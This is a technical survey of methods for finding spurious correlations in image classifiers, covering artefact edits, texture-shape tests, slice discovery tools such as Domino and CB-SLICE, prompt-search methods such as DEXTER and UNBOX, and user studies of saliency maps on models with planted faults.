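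Disabling a single concept can test whether the network uses it. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) examined seven ImageNet classes with known spurious correlations. For each class, people examined the network's internal connections for one image and identified a spurious feature. Disabling that feature also reduced the network's reliance on the spurious correlation in other images of the class, with little loss of accuracy.

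A dictionary usually describes only the model it came from, as *Learning a Unified Cross-Model Semantic Dictionary via Gated Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) points out, so entry 500 in one classifier does not correspond to entry 500 in another. Someone also has to decide which concepts are spurious, because a dictionary can't show whether a chest drain is a legitimate sign of a collapsed lung.

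### Pasting in the artefact

An edit to the image is easier to interpret because it doesn't depend on finding the right direction. *Post hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) uses such edits to define a spurious score. To compute it, one adds the artefact to images that lack it and that the network does not assign to the suspect class. The score is the share of these images that the network then assigns to the suspect class. The paper also found that TCAV can detect a visible artefact if the user knows what to test for.

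Suppose 200 X-rays have no token and the network classifies them all as free of pneumonia. If adding the token switches 170 of them to pneumonia, the spurious score is 170/200 = 0.85, with a 95% margin of error of about 0.05. Adebayo and colleagues treat a network as reliant on the artefact if its score is above 0.85, and as normal if its score is below 0.1 for every class and artefact they tested. They chose these limits to get clear cases for an experiment, but in a hospital a score of 0.3 would already be alarming.

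The score needs a control because pasting anything onto an X-ray may change the prediction. If a plain grey square of the same size in the same place makes 20 of the 200 images switch, the token's specific effect is closer to 0.75 than to 0.85. The average change in the class score is also worth recording. If the token adds 2 points but most images need 3 to switch, the spurious score is near zero even though the network clearly uses the token.

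With vision transformers, an edit can also leave out patches, for example through attention masking. In *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers*, Kang (2025) removes one patch at a time and finds that networks with the same architecture relied on spurious correlations to very different degrees depending on how they had been trained. Like occlusion, this test can miss redundant cues.

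### Swapping the background

Backgrounds were among the first shortcuts researchers tested for. In 2016, Ribeiro and colleagues used LIME to show that a classifier recognised wolves by the snow behind them, and in 2020 Xiao and colleagues found that networks readily base predictions on backgrounds. The images in the Waterbirds dataset are designed to test for this shortcut.

Cutting out a bird and pasting it elsewhere leaves unnatural edges and changes the lighting, so the control should be pasting it onto a new background of the same type. Suppose 5 predictions change when 100 correctly classified waterbirds are pasted onto different water scenes, and 40 change when the same birds are pasted onto land. The switch from water to land then accounts for about 35 of the 40 changes, and the pasting for the other 5.

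### Texture against shape

Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, set two cues against each other in the same picture. They used style transfer, which redraws one image with the textures of another, to make 1,280 pictures such as a cat with elephant skin. People and networks chose from 16 categories. Shape bias is

(answers matching the shape) / (answers matching the shape or the texture).

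| | Shape bias |
|---|---|
| People | 95.9% |
| AlexNet | 42.9% |
| GoogLeNet | 31.2% |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1% |
| VGG-16 | 17.2% |

Training a ResNet-50 on ImageNet photographs redrawn in the styles of random paintings, so that texture no longer indicated the class, raised its shape bias to 81%. Its accuracy on ordinary photographs was 60.2%, compared with 76.1% for the standard network. Training on both kinds of image and then fine-tuning on photographs gave 76.7% accuracy. The preference for texture therefore came largely from the training data. Texture is often a legitimate cue, so a low shape bias isn't a fault in itself.

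Later work found problems with the pictures and the measure. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) points out that the texture also fills the background. Removing the background texture raised the shape bias of ordinary networks about as much as training on redrawn images had in the standard test. Some of the original result may therefore reflect how much of the picture the texture covered.

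Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) add in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* that the ratio doesn't show how well a network recognises either cue. A network that identifies the shape in 8% of pictures and the texture in 2% has the same shape bias as one that identifies them in 80% and 20%. Restricting the possible answers also changes the ratio. On the original pictures, networks trained on ImageNet recognised the shape in 20% and the texture in 30% when they could choose only from the test's categories, but in 4% and 21% when they could choose any class. These averages give a shape bias of 40% in the first case and 16% in the second.

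The replacement test shows shape and texture in clearer pictures and allows any answer. Convolutional networks trained on ImageNet recognised 46% of the shapes and 63% of the textures. These networks can evidently use shape, but the two figures don't measure a preference because the shapes and textures come from different categories. *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust, shape-based AI vision* (2025) reports that training modelled on the development of human sight makes networks rely on shape, though it measures this with the disputed ratio. The claim that neural networks prefer texture is therefore too general for current models, since the result depends on how the network was trained and how the test was built.

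### Edits made with image generators

Cutting and pasting works for a token but not for age, sex or the type of scanner. An image generator can alter these features, or add a disease, as Cooke and colleagues did with chest X-rays. The aim is a counterfactual image, which shows how the picture would look if one thing had been different.

Delzer and Bender describe counterfactual explainers, programs that choose the edit themselves by searching for the smallest change that would reverse the network's decision. If the explainer removes the token from an X-ray and the diagnosis changes from pneumonia to healthy, the token is a likely cause of the original diagnosis. But the smallest change may be invisible, like the one that made VGG-16 classify a panda as a fur hat, so an explainer has to be restricted to changes that people can recognise.

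An edit can easily change more than intended. Cooke and colleagues' generator, for example, also enlarged the heart. A generator's training images have their own correlations, so if a certain token usually appears in scans from portable scanners, asking for the token may also make the image look like a portable scan. Even a perfect edit often replaces one feature with another. Giving a bird a striped belly removes its plain one, so Klotz and colleagues measure the response to the added attribute and to the removed one separately.

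The generator may also leave traces that people can't see, and Stojnić and colleagues found that networks can respond even to JPEG compression settings. One control is to have the generator reproduce the image without editing it. Suppose the classifier gives a pneumonia probability of 0.90 for the original X-ray, 0.70 for the unedited reproduction and 0.60 for the version without the token. Removing the token then accounts for only 0.10 of the 0.30 drop from the original, and the generator accounts for the other 0.20. For a small artefact, copying only the edited corner back into the original X-ray is safer because it leaves every other pixel unchanged.

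### Sensitivity and effect

A concept test and an edit can give opposite results without either being wrong. TCAV measures how the score responds to a very small change in a layer, usually for images of the suspect class. The spurious score measures the effect of adding the whole artefact to images that the network assigns to other classes. Suppose TCAV has found exactly the right direction for the token, every pneumonia X-ray has both the token and the text, and the other X-rays have neither and need 2 more points to be classified as pneumonia.

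| Effect on the pneumonia score | TCAV score | Spurious score |
|---|---|---|
| The token adds 0.01 | 1 | 0 |
| The token adds 5 | 1 | 1 |
| The token or the text adds 5, and both together also add 5 | 0 | 1 |

TCAV gives the highest possible score to a token that never changes a diagnosis (first row) and the lowest possible score to a serious shortcut (last row). In the last row, the text has already raised the classifier's pneumonia score to its maximum, so S is zero for every pneumonia X-ray, and TCAV counts zeros the same way as negative values.

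An edit is therefore the better test for a token, which is easy to paste in or paint out. A concept test is more useful for a feature such as the patient's age, because it needs only labelled examples, whereas a realistic edit would have to change the bones, heart and lungs together.

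## Finding biases nobody suspected

Pasting in a token or testing a concept can only check a feature that somebody has already thought of. Slice discovery instead starts from the classifier's mistakes and looks for error slices, which are groups of images that share a describable property and that the model classifies unusually badly. Pneumonia X-rays without the token are one example. SpRAy, which clusters saliency maps, can also find unexpected groups, but it doesn't look for groups with many errors.

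Most slice discovery methods have three steps:

1. Turn each validation image (a labelled image kept out of training) into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for images with similar content.
2. Group images that have similar embeddings and that the classifier gets wrong in the same way.
3. Describe what the images in each group have in common.

Suppose 450 of 500 pneumonia X-rays have the token, and the classifier detects pneumonia in 98% of them but in only 40% of the 50 without it. It misses 39 cases in all, 30 of which lack the token. A good method would group those 30. A person or program would then have to notice that the token is missing from all of them.

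### The Waterbirds dataset

Researchers have tried many of these methods on Waterbirds, the collection of birds pasted onto land and water backgrounds, which show bamboo forest, other forest, lakes and the ocean. Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026), in *CB-SLICE*, give the number of training images in each group:

| | Land background | Water background |
|---|---|---|
| Land birds | 3,498 | 184 |
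| Waterbirds | 56 | 1,057 |

In the training set, the background matches the bird in 95% of the images of each class. The official validation and test sets break this link by showing half of each class on the wrong background. This makes the fault much easier to find than it would be for a developer whose validation and training images come from the same source. Konforti and colleagues therefore resampled the validation set to match the training set, which left 44 waterbirds on land and 155 land birds on water among 3,696 images.

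Waterbirds has one well-known fault, so finding it shows that a method can recover a bias, but not that it would have surprised anyone.

### Domino

Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Domino*, group images with a mixture model, which treats the dataset as a blend of several slices and estimates how likely each image is to belong to each one. The probability that an image belongs to slice j is proportional to

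P(j) × P(z | j) × [P(y | j) × P(ŷ | j)]^γ,

where z is the image's embedding, y its true label and ŷ the classifier's prediction. The number γ sets how much the label and prediction count compared with the image's content.

Suppose the classifier labels a pneumonia X-ray healthy. The X-ray's embedding is three times as typical of slice B as of slice A, but the classifier labels 90% of the images in A healthy and only 10% of those in B. If the slices are otherwise alike, the X-ray has a 25% chance of belonging to A when γ is 0. When γ is 1, the odds of A to B are 0.9 × 1 to 0.1 × 3, so the chance is 75%.

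The embeddings come from CLIP or a similar model that places images and text in the same space, so Domino can also describe a slice in words. It averages the embeddings in the slice, subtracts the average for the slice's most common class, and picks the phrase that best matches the difference. The subtraction keeps Domino from describing a slice of pneumonia X-rays as "pneumonia".

Eyuboglu and colleagues tested Domino in 1,235 settings, each with a dataset, a model and at least one slice known to cause errors. The data were photographs, chest X-rays and recordings of brain activity. Domino found the slice in 36% of the settings, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods. For photograph slices that came from a correlation between the label and another feature, Domino ranked the slice's correct name or a synonym first among thousands of phrases 41% of the time.

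For these correlation slices, however, a much simpler method grouped photographs better than Domino's mixture model. It sorts images only by true label and predicted label, so all missed pneumonia cases form one group. The X-ray example shows why this can work, because 77% of the missed cases have no token, compared with only 10% of all pneumonia cases. Someone looking for a strong shortcut should therefore examine the missed cases and false alarms before trying a more complicated method.

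### Bias-to-Text

Kim, Mo and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering and Mitigating Visual Biases through Keyword Explanation*, skip the clustering. Their method, Bias-to-Text, has a captioning model describe the images of one class that the classifier gets wrong, and extracts common keywords from the captions. It then scores each keyword a by

(average CLIP similarity of a to the wrong images) − (average CLIP similarity of a to the right images).

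A word such as "bird" fits both sets equally well, so it scores close to zero. For waterbirds, "bamboo" scored 2.85 and "forest" 2.27, while "bird" scored −0.09. Bias-to-Text also found that a model mistook ants for bees when the picture contained flowers, and that wardrobes in photographs from low-income countries matched the keyword "cave".

Kim, Mo and colleagues report a correlation of −0.95 between a keyword's score and the classifier's performance on images that match the keyword. This is weaker support than it looks, because both numbers measure how well CLIP similarity to the keyword separates correctly classified images from misclassified ones. The score expresses that separation as a difference between averages. The two would agree closely even if CLIP matched the keyword to the wrong images. For a keyword like "bamboo", a better check is to have people pick out the images that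 show bamboo and then measure the classifier's accuracy on them.

The keywords describe the images a classifier gets wrong, which usually show the opposite of the cue it relies on. For example, "man" is a keyword for blond people whom a hair-colour classifier misses, because the classifier associates blond hair with women. The hospital token is therefore hard to find from the missed pneumonia cases, which have no token, because captions seldom mention what is absent from a picture. The token could still appear as a keyword for healthy patients misclassified as ill, if the captions mention it. Kim, Mo and colleagues warn that captioning models trained on web images may produce uninformative captions for medical and satellite images.

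A keyword can also point to labelling errors. In ImageNet, the keyword "bee" led to pictures of bees mislabelled as flies, which the classifier had correctly identified as bees.

### Concept bottleneck models

Domino, Bias-to-Text and similar methods describe pictures with captions from a separate model. Konforti and colleagues object that the classifier may have used something the captions don't describe. Their alternative, CB-SLICE, requires a classifier that computes its predictions from named concepts.

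Such a classifier is called a concept bottleneck model. Its first part, the concept encoder, estimates the probability that each concept on a fixed list is present in the image. Its second part, the label predictor, computes the class from these probabilities alone. A model for skin lesions might first predict "asymmetry" and "dark skin" and then "melanoma". Training usually requires labels for every concept as well as for the class, but one can then change a single concept prediction, such as "asymmetry", and see exactly how the diagnosis changes.

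### How CB-SLICE forms and names slices

CB-SLICE uses only the validation images that the model gets wrong. It first looks for the concepts that affect these predictions most. For a concept with predicted probability c, it computes

T = (1 − c) × D(p₀ ‖ p) + c × D(p₁ ‖ p).

Here p is the original set of class probabilities, and p₀ and p₁ are the probabilities after setting the concept to absent and present, respectively. D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how much two sets of probabilities differ. CB-SLICE averages T over the errors in each class and, in the experiments, keeps the ten highest-scoring concepts per class.

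This score favours concepts that the model predicts with low confidence, which is a weakness because a shortcut is often a cue that is very easy to recognise. The label predictors in the experiments receive only yes-or-no concept values, so setting a concept to the value already predicted changes nothing, and one of the score's two terms is zero. Suppose the model predicts that the token is present, and setting it to absent lowers the pneumonia probability from 0.8 to 0.3. The divergence is then about 0.58. If the model predicts the token with 60% confidence, T = 0.4 × 0.58, or about 0.23. With 99% confidence, T = 0.01 × 0.58, or about 0.006.

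Next, CB-SLICE groups the errors by their scores on the selected concepts. It converts each score c, a probability, to log-odds, log(c/(1 − c)), which is 0 for a probability of 0.5, 2.2 for 0.9 and 4.6 for 0.99. Like Domino, it fits a mixture model. Two extra terms in the loss favor slices whose members have the same true concepts and the same predicted concepts. One slice might contain small birds whose predicted size is medium.

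CB-SLICE names a slice by setting each concept to absent and to present and measuring how much this changes the probability that an image belongs to the slice. The concepts with the largest average effect become the slice's keywords. Because the validation images have concept labels, CB-SLICE can also show whether the model predicted each keyword correctly.

If the model got the keywords wrong, the concept encoder is the part to fix. If it got the keywords right but the class wrong, the label predictor probably saw too few examples of that combination. Konforti and colleagues demonstrate the second case with a model that adds pairs of handwritten digits. In training, 225 of the 250 pairs of ones were red. The model recognised both digits in the other 25 pairs but got the sum wrong.

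On Waterbirds, one slice consisted of land birds that the model mistook for waterbirds, and its keywords included a wrongly predicted "medium size". About 94% of the medium-sized birds in the data are waterbirds. The background alone can't explain the errors, because the model classified about 80% of land birds on water correctly. This diagnosis is more specific than "water background", but it would be stronger if Konforti and colleagues had corrected the size prediction for these birds and counted how many errors disappeared, which is easy to do with a concept bottleneck model.

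### Benchmark results for CB-SLICE

Konforti and colleagues compared CB-SLICE with five other methods on four datasets with known error slices. Precision@10 measures how many of the ten images that most clearly belong to a slice come from the known group. Purity measures the share of the whole slice that comes from that group. Both use the best-matching slice for each known group. The table gives results for concept bottleneck models whose two parts were trained together.

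| Dataset | Precision@10, CB-SLICE | Precision@10, best other | Purity, CB-SLICE | Purity, best other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 0.83 | 0.62 | 0.76 | 0.25 |
| CelebA (faces) | 0.84 | 0.64 | 0.66 | 0.53 |
| MetaShift (cats and dogs) | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.72 |
| Digit sums | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.56 |

CB-SLICE has an advantage over the other methods because it groups only errors. On Waterbirds, the two known groups make up 4.2% and 1.2% of the validation images, so a method that grouped all the images at random would have an average purity of about 0.03. An ordinary clustering algorithm scored 0.03. The reported accuracies imply about 95 errors, of which 30 are land birds on water and 16 are waterbirds on land. Grouping only the errors at random would therefore give an average purity of about 0.24. CB-SLICE's 0.76 is still far better, but for a fair comparison the other methods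 should also have been given only the errors. With 95 errors in ten slices, the average slice also has fewer than ten images, so precision@10 depends on very few images.

A developer with an ordinary classifier would have to build a concept bottleneck model to use CB-SLICE. The new model could have different faults, so the developer may learn little about the original classifier from a slice found in the new one. In the MetaShift data, where most cats are indoors and most dogs outdoors, the ordinary network classified 68% of outdoor cats correctly, while the concept bottleneck model classified only 38% correctly.

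The criticism of captions is correct, but CB-SLICE only partly avoids the problem. For a slice of women whom a classifier mistook for men, Bias-to-Text gave the keyword "native" and Domino gave "man", and neither is a useful explanation. CB-SLICE takes its keywords from the model's own concept predictions, but on MetaShift, CLIP supplied the concept labels, so a separate model influenced those explanations too. Konforti and colleagues also support their claim of better explanations with selected examples and don't measure faithfulness.

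CB-SLICE also can't identify a concept that isn't on its list. For Waterbirds, Konforti and colleagues added the four backgrounds to 112 concepts describing the birds, and for the digits they added "red". Without "token" on the list, a hospital's model could still use the token to predict other concepts, such as a shadow on the lung. CB-SLICE might then correctly report that the model often predicts shadows that aren't there, but the developer would still have to find out why.

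### What people conclude from a slice

A slice helps only if the person looking at it draws the right conclusion. Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues tested this in *Where Does My Model Underperform?* (2023) with 15 computer science students and a network that recognised objects in COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs. Each student saw 12 slices of up to 20 images and wrote down where they thought the network did badly, for example on "broccoli on pizza". Some slices came from Domino and some from PlaneSpot, which clusters images after reducing the network's own embeddings to two dimensions. The rest were random samples of errors.

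Johnson and colleagues then looked for other photographs that fitted each description. They counted a hypothesis as correct if the network's accuracy on these was at least 20 percentage points below its accuracy for that kind of object. They found enough photographs to check 136 of the 180 hypotheses.

| Source of the slice | Correct hypotheses |
|---|---|
| Domino | 73% |
| PlaneSpot | 49% |
| Random errors | 35% |

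Only the difference between Domino and random errors was statistically significant. The individual verdicts are also uncertain because some are based on as few as 15 photographs, and an accuracy of 50% on 15 photographs has a margin of error of about 25 points.

Hypotheses were no more likely to be correct when the student's description fitted the slice well. When at least 15 of the 20 images matched the description, 60% of the hypotheses were correct, compared with 61% for all Domino and PlaneSpot slices. *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models* (Plumb, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) explains how a slice that fits its description can still mislead. Suppose a network recognises 180 of 200 zebras photographed with people. A method that searches for errors may return only the other 20, so the network's accuracy on zebras with people looks like 0%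 when it is really 90%.

People also interpreted the same slice differently. Three students described each slice, and all three agreed on only 25% of the Domino and PlaneSpot slices. They gave three different descriptions for 30%. A description is therefore best treated as a hypothesis to check on new images, including images that fit it but that the classifier labels correctly.

Some later tools make this check easier. Yan, Xuan and colleagues (2025) cite these findings as a reason for building *VISLIX*, an interactive program for networks that locate objects. A user can describe a suspected group in words, and the program finds matching cases and calculates how well the network does on them. CB-SLICE has no such check for new faults. Konforti and colleagues inspected only by eye the slices that matched no known group, and that kind of judgement misled many of the students.

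### Benchmarks with planted blind spots

Plumb and colleagues wanted to know how many of a network's weak points these methods miss. Nobody has a complete list of a network's weak points on real photographs, so the researchers generated simple images of shapes and trained networks to detect whether a square was present. To plant a blind spot, they mislabeled every training image of a certain kind, such as those with both a square and a circle. The trained networks were almost always wrong on images in the blind spots and about 99% accurate on the rest.

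To count as finding a blind spot, a method had to cover at least 80% of its images, using only groups in which at least 80% of the images belonged to that blind spot. Plumb and colleagues also planted blind spots in networks trained on COCO, such as one for elephants with people. For these networks, they lowered both thresholds to 50%.

| Method | Blind spots found, shapes | Blind spots found, COCO |
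|---|---|---|
| PlaneSpot | 88% | 48% |
| Spotlight | 79% | 14% |
| Domino | 64% | 38% |
| Barlow | 43% | 9% |

Even the best method missed about half of the planted blind spots in photographs, under the easier rules. All the methods did worse when a network had several blind spots, partly because they tended to merge separate blind spots. Most also did worse when a blind spot was narrowly defined and therefore rare. A real classifier is likely to have several blind spots of different sizes, so tests with a single planted one overstate how well these methods work.

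These networks failed on nearly every image in a blind spot of the shapes benchmark. A shortcut often causes errors on only some of the images in a group, as with the land birds on water, and this should make the group harder to find. Plumb and colleagues acknowledge that blind spots made with wrong labels may differ from natural ones.

PlaneSpot found more of the planted blind spots than Domino, but the students formed more correct hypotheses with Domino. Their advantage with Domino was not statistically significant at most of the thresholds Johnson and colleagues tried. Even so, the method that finds more planted blind spots may not be the one that helps people most.

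### Errors without a cause, and shortcuts without errors

A slice shows where accuracy falls but not why. If a network misses broccoli on pizza, the cause may be that it relies on the plate to recognize broccoli, that melted cheese hides the broccoli, or that the pieces are small. Only the first is a reliance on context. *Error Discovery by Clustering Influence Embeddings* (2023) tries to get closer to the cause by grouping images according to how the training examples influenced their predictions. Confirming a cause still requires changing it, for instance by pasting the same piece of broccoli onto a plate and onto a pizza.

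Slice discovery also can't find a shortcut that causes no errors. If every pneumonia X-ray in the validation set has the token and no healthy patient's X-ray does, a classifier that uses only the token gets everything right and leaves no errors to group. Slice discovery may still miss the shortcut if there are only a few exceptions. If 5 of 500 pneumonia X-rays lack the token and the classifier misses 3 of them, a clustering algorithm has little chance of separating those 3 from the other mistakes.

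### Feature synthesis

Feature synthesis doesn't need errors or even a collection of images. It creates an artificial image x that strongly excites a chosen class or internal unit of the network:

x* = the image x with the highest score S(x)

Activation maximisation searches for the input that gets the highest score S from a classifier for a given class. Searching over individual pixels often produces abstract patterns that people can't interpret, so newer methods search over text prompts instead. An image generator G draws each prompt t, and the program looks for the prompt with the highest S(G(t)). If the highest-scoring pictures for "waterbird" show an empty lake, the classifier evidently responds to water.

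*DEXTER* (Carnemolla, Pennisi et al., 2025) uses a language model to fill in the blanks in a prompt and an image generator to draw the result. It then backpropagates from the class probability, through the classifier and the generator, to a vector that steers the choice of words. This signal was too weak on its own, so a second loss term rewards words that have worked well so far. The search takes about ten minutes per class.

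The DEXTER paper tested its prompts on 30 ImageNet classes, 15 of which previous work had linked to spurious features. For each class, it generated 100 pictures and counted how many activated the class. In the 15 classes with spurious features, the average was 63 with DEXTER's prompts and 43 with the class name alone. In the other 15, the averages were 88 and 86. DEXTER's prompts therefore helped mainly where the classifier responds to something besides the named object, although the results varied widely within each set of classes. For "dog sled", none of the five most active features in one network showed a sled.

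DEXTER can also write a report on a class by generating 50 pictures that activate it, captioning them, and having a language model summarise the captions. Carnemolla, Pennisi and colleagues tried this on classifiers that distinguished people in their twenties from people in their fifties. One was trained on data in which most of the younger people were men and most of the older people were women, and another was trained on balanced data. Participants in a user study gave the reports on the first classifier an average of about 4.2 out of 5, and those on the second about 3.9. But the researchers had told participants about the bias beforehand, so the ratings don't show whether someone who didn't suspect it would have learned of it from the report.

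### Searching with only the output probabilities

DEXTER needs the classifier's weights in order to compute gradients. Carnemolla, Russo and colleagues (2026), in *UNBOX*, use only the probabilities that the classifier returns, so their method also works on a commercial system that keeps its weights and training data secret. It repeats a short loop:

1. An image generator draws the current prompt, and the classifier returns the probability of the target class.
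2. The program compares this probability with a running average of earlier ones, and with a target.
3. It turns both comparisons into a sentence of advice. If the average was 0.30, the new value is 0.45 and the target is 0.90, the advice is to continue in the same direction but make larger changes.
4. One language model suggests an edit, and a second one rewrites the prompt.

UNBOX also takes single words from successful prompts, generates a picture from each one alone, and keeps the words whose pictures score highest for the class. In one network, pictures of water, waves and sea animals often triggered the class "snorkel" even when they contained no snorkel. Each step takes about 15 seconds on two high-end processors, so the maximum of 1,000 steps takes just over four hours per class.

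Carnemolla, Russo and colleagues also compared the words UNBOX found with the class names. The similarity was 0.64 for a convolutional network and 0.49 for a vision transformer. They point out that a low similarity may be due to a biased classifier rather than a bad description. For the same reason, a high similarity doesn't prove that a description is faithful to the classifier. If a network recognises snorkels by the sea around them, for example, the word "snorkel" matches the class name but doesn't describe what the network detects.

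The search for biases on Waterbirds started from the prompt "a picture of a bird". Whenever a generated picture strongly activated a class, a vision-language model listed five details in it, and the program counted how often each detail came up over the whole search. The typical details were "branch" for land birds and "water" for waterbirds.

### What accuracy after debiasing measures

The studies of Bias-to-Text, DEXTER and UNBOX all use their words to repair a classifier. CLIP sorts the training images into groups according to the words, and a retraining method then uses the groups to improve the worst one. These are the results on Waterbirds:

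| Source of the group labels | Worst-group accuracy | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None, ordinary training | 62.6% | 97.3% |
| True backgrounds | 89.9% | 91.5% |
| Bias-to-Text | 90.7% | 92.1% |
| DEXTER | 90.5% | 92.0% |
| UNBOX | 88.6% | 91.0% |

UNBOX's 88.6% is impressive for a search that used only output probabilities. But the repair, like DEXTER's, also needed the training images and their class labels, so nobody could repeat it on a commercial system with secret data. The figure also measures discovery only indirectly, because CLIP does most of the sorting of images, and "forest", "branch" and "land" may all produce nearly the same groups. All three methods come within about a point of the result obtained with the true backgrounds, so Waterbirds is no longer much use for comparing them.

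The image generator can introduce its own bias. Generators usually draw ducks on ponds, so a search for pictures of waterbirds would probably turn up "water" even if the classifier ignored the background. One control is to run the same search on a classifier trained with balanced backgrounds. If 80 of 100 successful pictures show water for the suspect classifier and 70 of 100 do for the balanced one, most of the water comes from the generator. Another control is to generate the background without a bird, as UNBOX does when it tests words one at a time.

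A search through prompts is also limited to features that people can put into words and a generator can draw. Carnemolla, Russo and colleagues found that UNBOX performed poorly on howler monkeys, probably because the classifier relied on fine textures in the foliage. A hospital's metal token is easy to describe, but the generator's training data, mainly web images, may not include one. UNBOX could then search for hours without drawing the token that raises the pneumonia score, whereas a person looking through the false alarms might notice it quickly.

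## Local and global methods compared on planted faults

Nobody has a complete list of a real classifier's faults, so it is hard to tell which ones a method has missed. Experimenters therefore plant faults in models and check whether an explanation method exposes them and whether its users notice them.

### Wolves and snow

The best-known success of a saliency map involved a planted fault. In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) trained a classifier to tell wolves from huskies, using 20 photographs chosen so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On 60 more photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, whatever the animal looked like.

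They then showed ten predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine learning course. Eight predictions were correct. In the other two, the classifier labeled a wolf without snow as a husky and a husky on snow as a wolf. The students said whether they trusted the classifier and how they thought it told the animals apart. They answered again after seeing the same photographs with LIME maps.

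| | Before the maps | After the maps |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Named snow or the background as a possible cue | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The maps evidently helped. No control group took a second look without them, but a second look alone would hardly have made 13 more students mention snow. But the task was very easy, because snow fills much of a picture, both of the classifier's errors suggested it, and the students had to say what the classifier was using. An engineer who inspects a few dozen X-rays may see no hospital token at all, and no one prompts her to check the corners for one.

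### Four bugs and fifteen methods

In 2020, Adebayo and colleagues planted four bugs and computed maps with 15 attribution methods. They used SSIM, which is 1 for identical maps, to measure how alike two maps look.

| Planted bug | Maps compared | SSIM |
|---|---|---|
| Birds always on sky, dogs always on bamboo forest | The full picture and its background alone | 0.78–0.98 |
| 10% of training labels flipped | The same training image with the right label and with the wrong one | 0.73–0.99 |
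| Weights reset from the top layer down | The original network and the damaged one | High for guided backpropagation and similar methods |
| Pictures of clothing given to a network trained on digits | That network and one trained on clothing | 0.41–0.92 |

A high value is a success in the first row and a failure in the others. In the first row, the network classified 97% of empty backgrounds as the animal associated with them, so a correct map should change little when the animal is removed. In the other rows, a high value means that a defective model's map looks like a sound model's.

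VarGrad's success on the background is doubtful. It had the highest score there, 0.98, but only 0.075 when its maps were compared with a plain mask of the whole background, on which most methods scored between 0.44 and 0.70. It also scored 0.92 in the last row, for two networks trained on different tasks. Its maps are probably close to blank in most places, which would make them look alike whatever the networks do.

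The result for flipped labels makes sense because a saliency map shows where the evidence is, and a beagle labelled "bird" is still the most distinctive thing in its picture. The network may also not have learned many of the wrong labels. Its training accuracy was about 93%, and if that was measured against labels that included the flipped ones, it could have predicted the true class for up to two thirds of the mislabelled images. Either way, looking at saliency maps is a poor way to find labelling errors.

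The last row shows that a visual check can mislead. For the plain gradient, the two networks' maps looked similar, with an SSIM of 0.70, but their rankings of pixels by importance were almost unrelated, with a rank correlation of 0.001.

### What 54 participants relied on

The same study asked 54 people, most with some experience of machine learning, to act as quality testers for a company selling a dog-breed classifier. They saw photographs, predicted breeds and saliency maps, and rated from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely") whether they would recommend the model for sale. They firmly rejected models that had a reset top layer or had been trained on random labels, but mostly because the predicted breeds were wrong. Since all the labels were random, a much cruder fault than flipping 10% of them, participants had little need for the maps.

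The model with the background shortcut was a better test of the maps because it named the breeds correctly. Its average ratings depended on the saliency method:

| | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal model | 3.88 | 3.77 | 2.81 |
| Model with background shortcut | 2.35 | 1.98 | 3.05 |

With the gradient and SmoothGrad, people rated the faulty model more than 1.5 points lower than the normal one, and most said that the map had not highlighted what they expected. With Integrated Gradients, they rated the faulty model slightly higher. As Adebayo and colleagues emphasise, participants were uncertain about the faulty model and some still recommended it. But the gradient and SmoothGrad results also show that maps can raise suspicion when the shortcut is a large background.

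It is unclear how much of the suspicion came from the maps, because no group rated the models without them. Some participants may have spotted the pattern in the photographs, since each breed had its own background, such as a canyon for the beagles and a blue sky for the Chihuahuas.

### Known and unknown signals

The participants in these experiments saw the suspicious feature in the pictures. In 2022, Adebayo and colleagues studied cases where the user neither suspects the feature nor sees it. They call an artefact a known signal if the user already has it in mind, and an unknown signal otherwise.

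The experiments used three planted artefacts: a hospital tag reading "MGH", a pattern of vertical stripes, and a blurred background. Each appeared in the training images of only one class. The tasks were estimating a child's age group from a hand X-ray, grading knee arthritis, and recognising ten breeds of dog. The spurious score, which measures how often adding the artefact changes a prediction, confirmed that the faulty models relied on the artefact and the normal ones did not.

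For saliency maps, they computed four similarities, again with SSIM:

- **Known signal:** the faulty model's map of an image with the artefact, compared with a mask that marks only the artefact. High is good.
- **Unknown signal:** the faulty model's map of an image without the artefact, compared with the normal model's map of that image. High is bad, because the faulty model looks normal.
- **False alarm, models:** the two models' maps of an image with the artefact, compared with each other. High is bad.
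- **False alarm, mask:** the normal model's map of an image with the artefact, compared with the mask. High is bad, because the map marks an artefact that the model doesn't rely on.

These are the results for the tag:

| Task and method | Known signal | Unknown signal | False alarm, models | False alarm, mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand: gradient | 0.65 | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.56 |
| Hand: SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.39 | 0.55 | 0.53 |
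| Hand: Integrated Gradients | 0.67 | 0.35 | 0.53 | 0.46 |
| Hand: guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.61 |
| Knee: gradient | 0.51 | 0.32 | 0.46 | 0.42 |
| Knee: SmoothGrad | 0.49 | 0.33 | 0.47 | 0.48 |
| Knee: Integrated Gradients | 0.47 | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.41 |
| Knee: guided backpropagation | 0.76 | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.63 |
| Dogs: gradient | 0.71 | 0.42 | 0.59 | 0.76 |
| Dogs: SmoothGrad | 0.76 | 0.41 | 0.64 | 0.73 |
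| Dogs: Integrated Gradients | 0.79 | 0.39 | 0.68 | 0.77 |
| Dogs: guided backpropagation | 0.88 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.81 |

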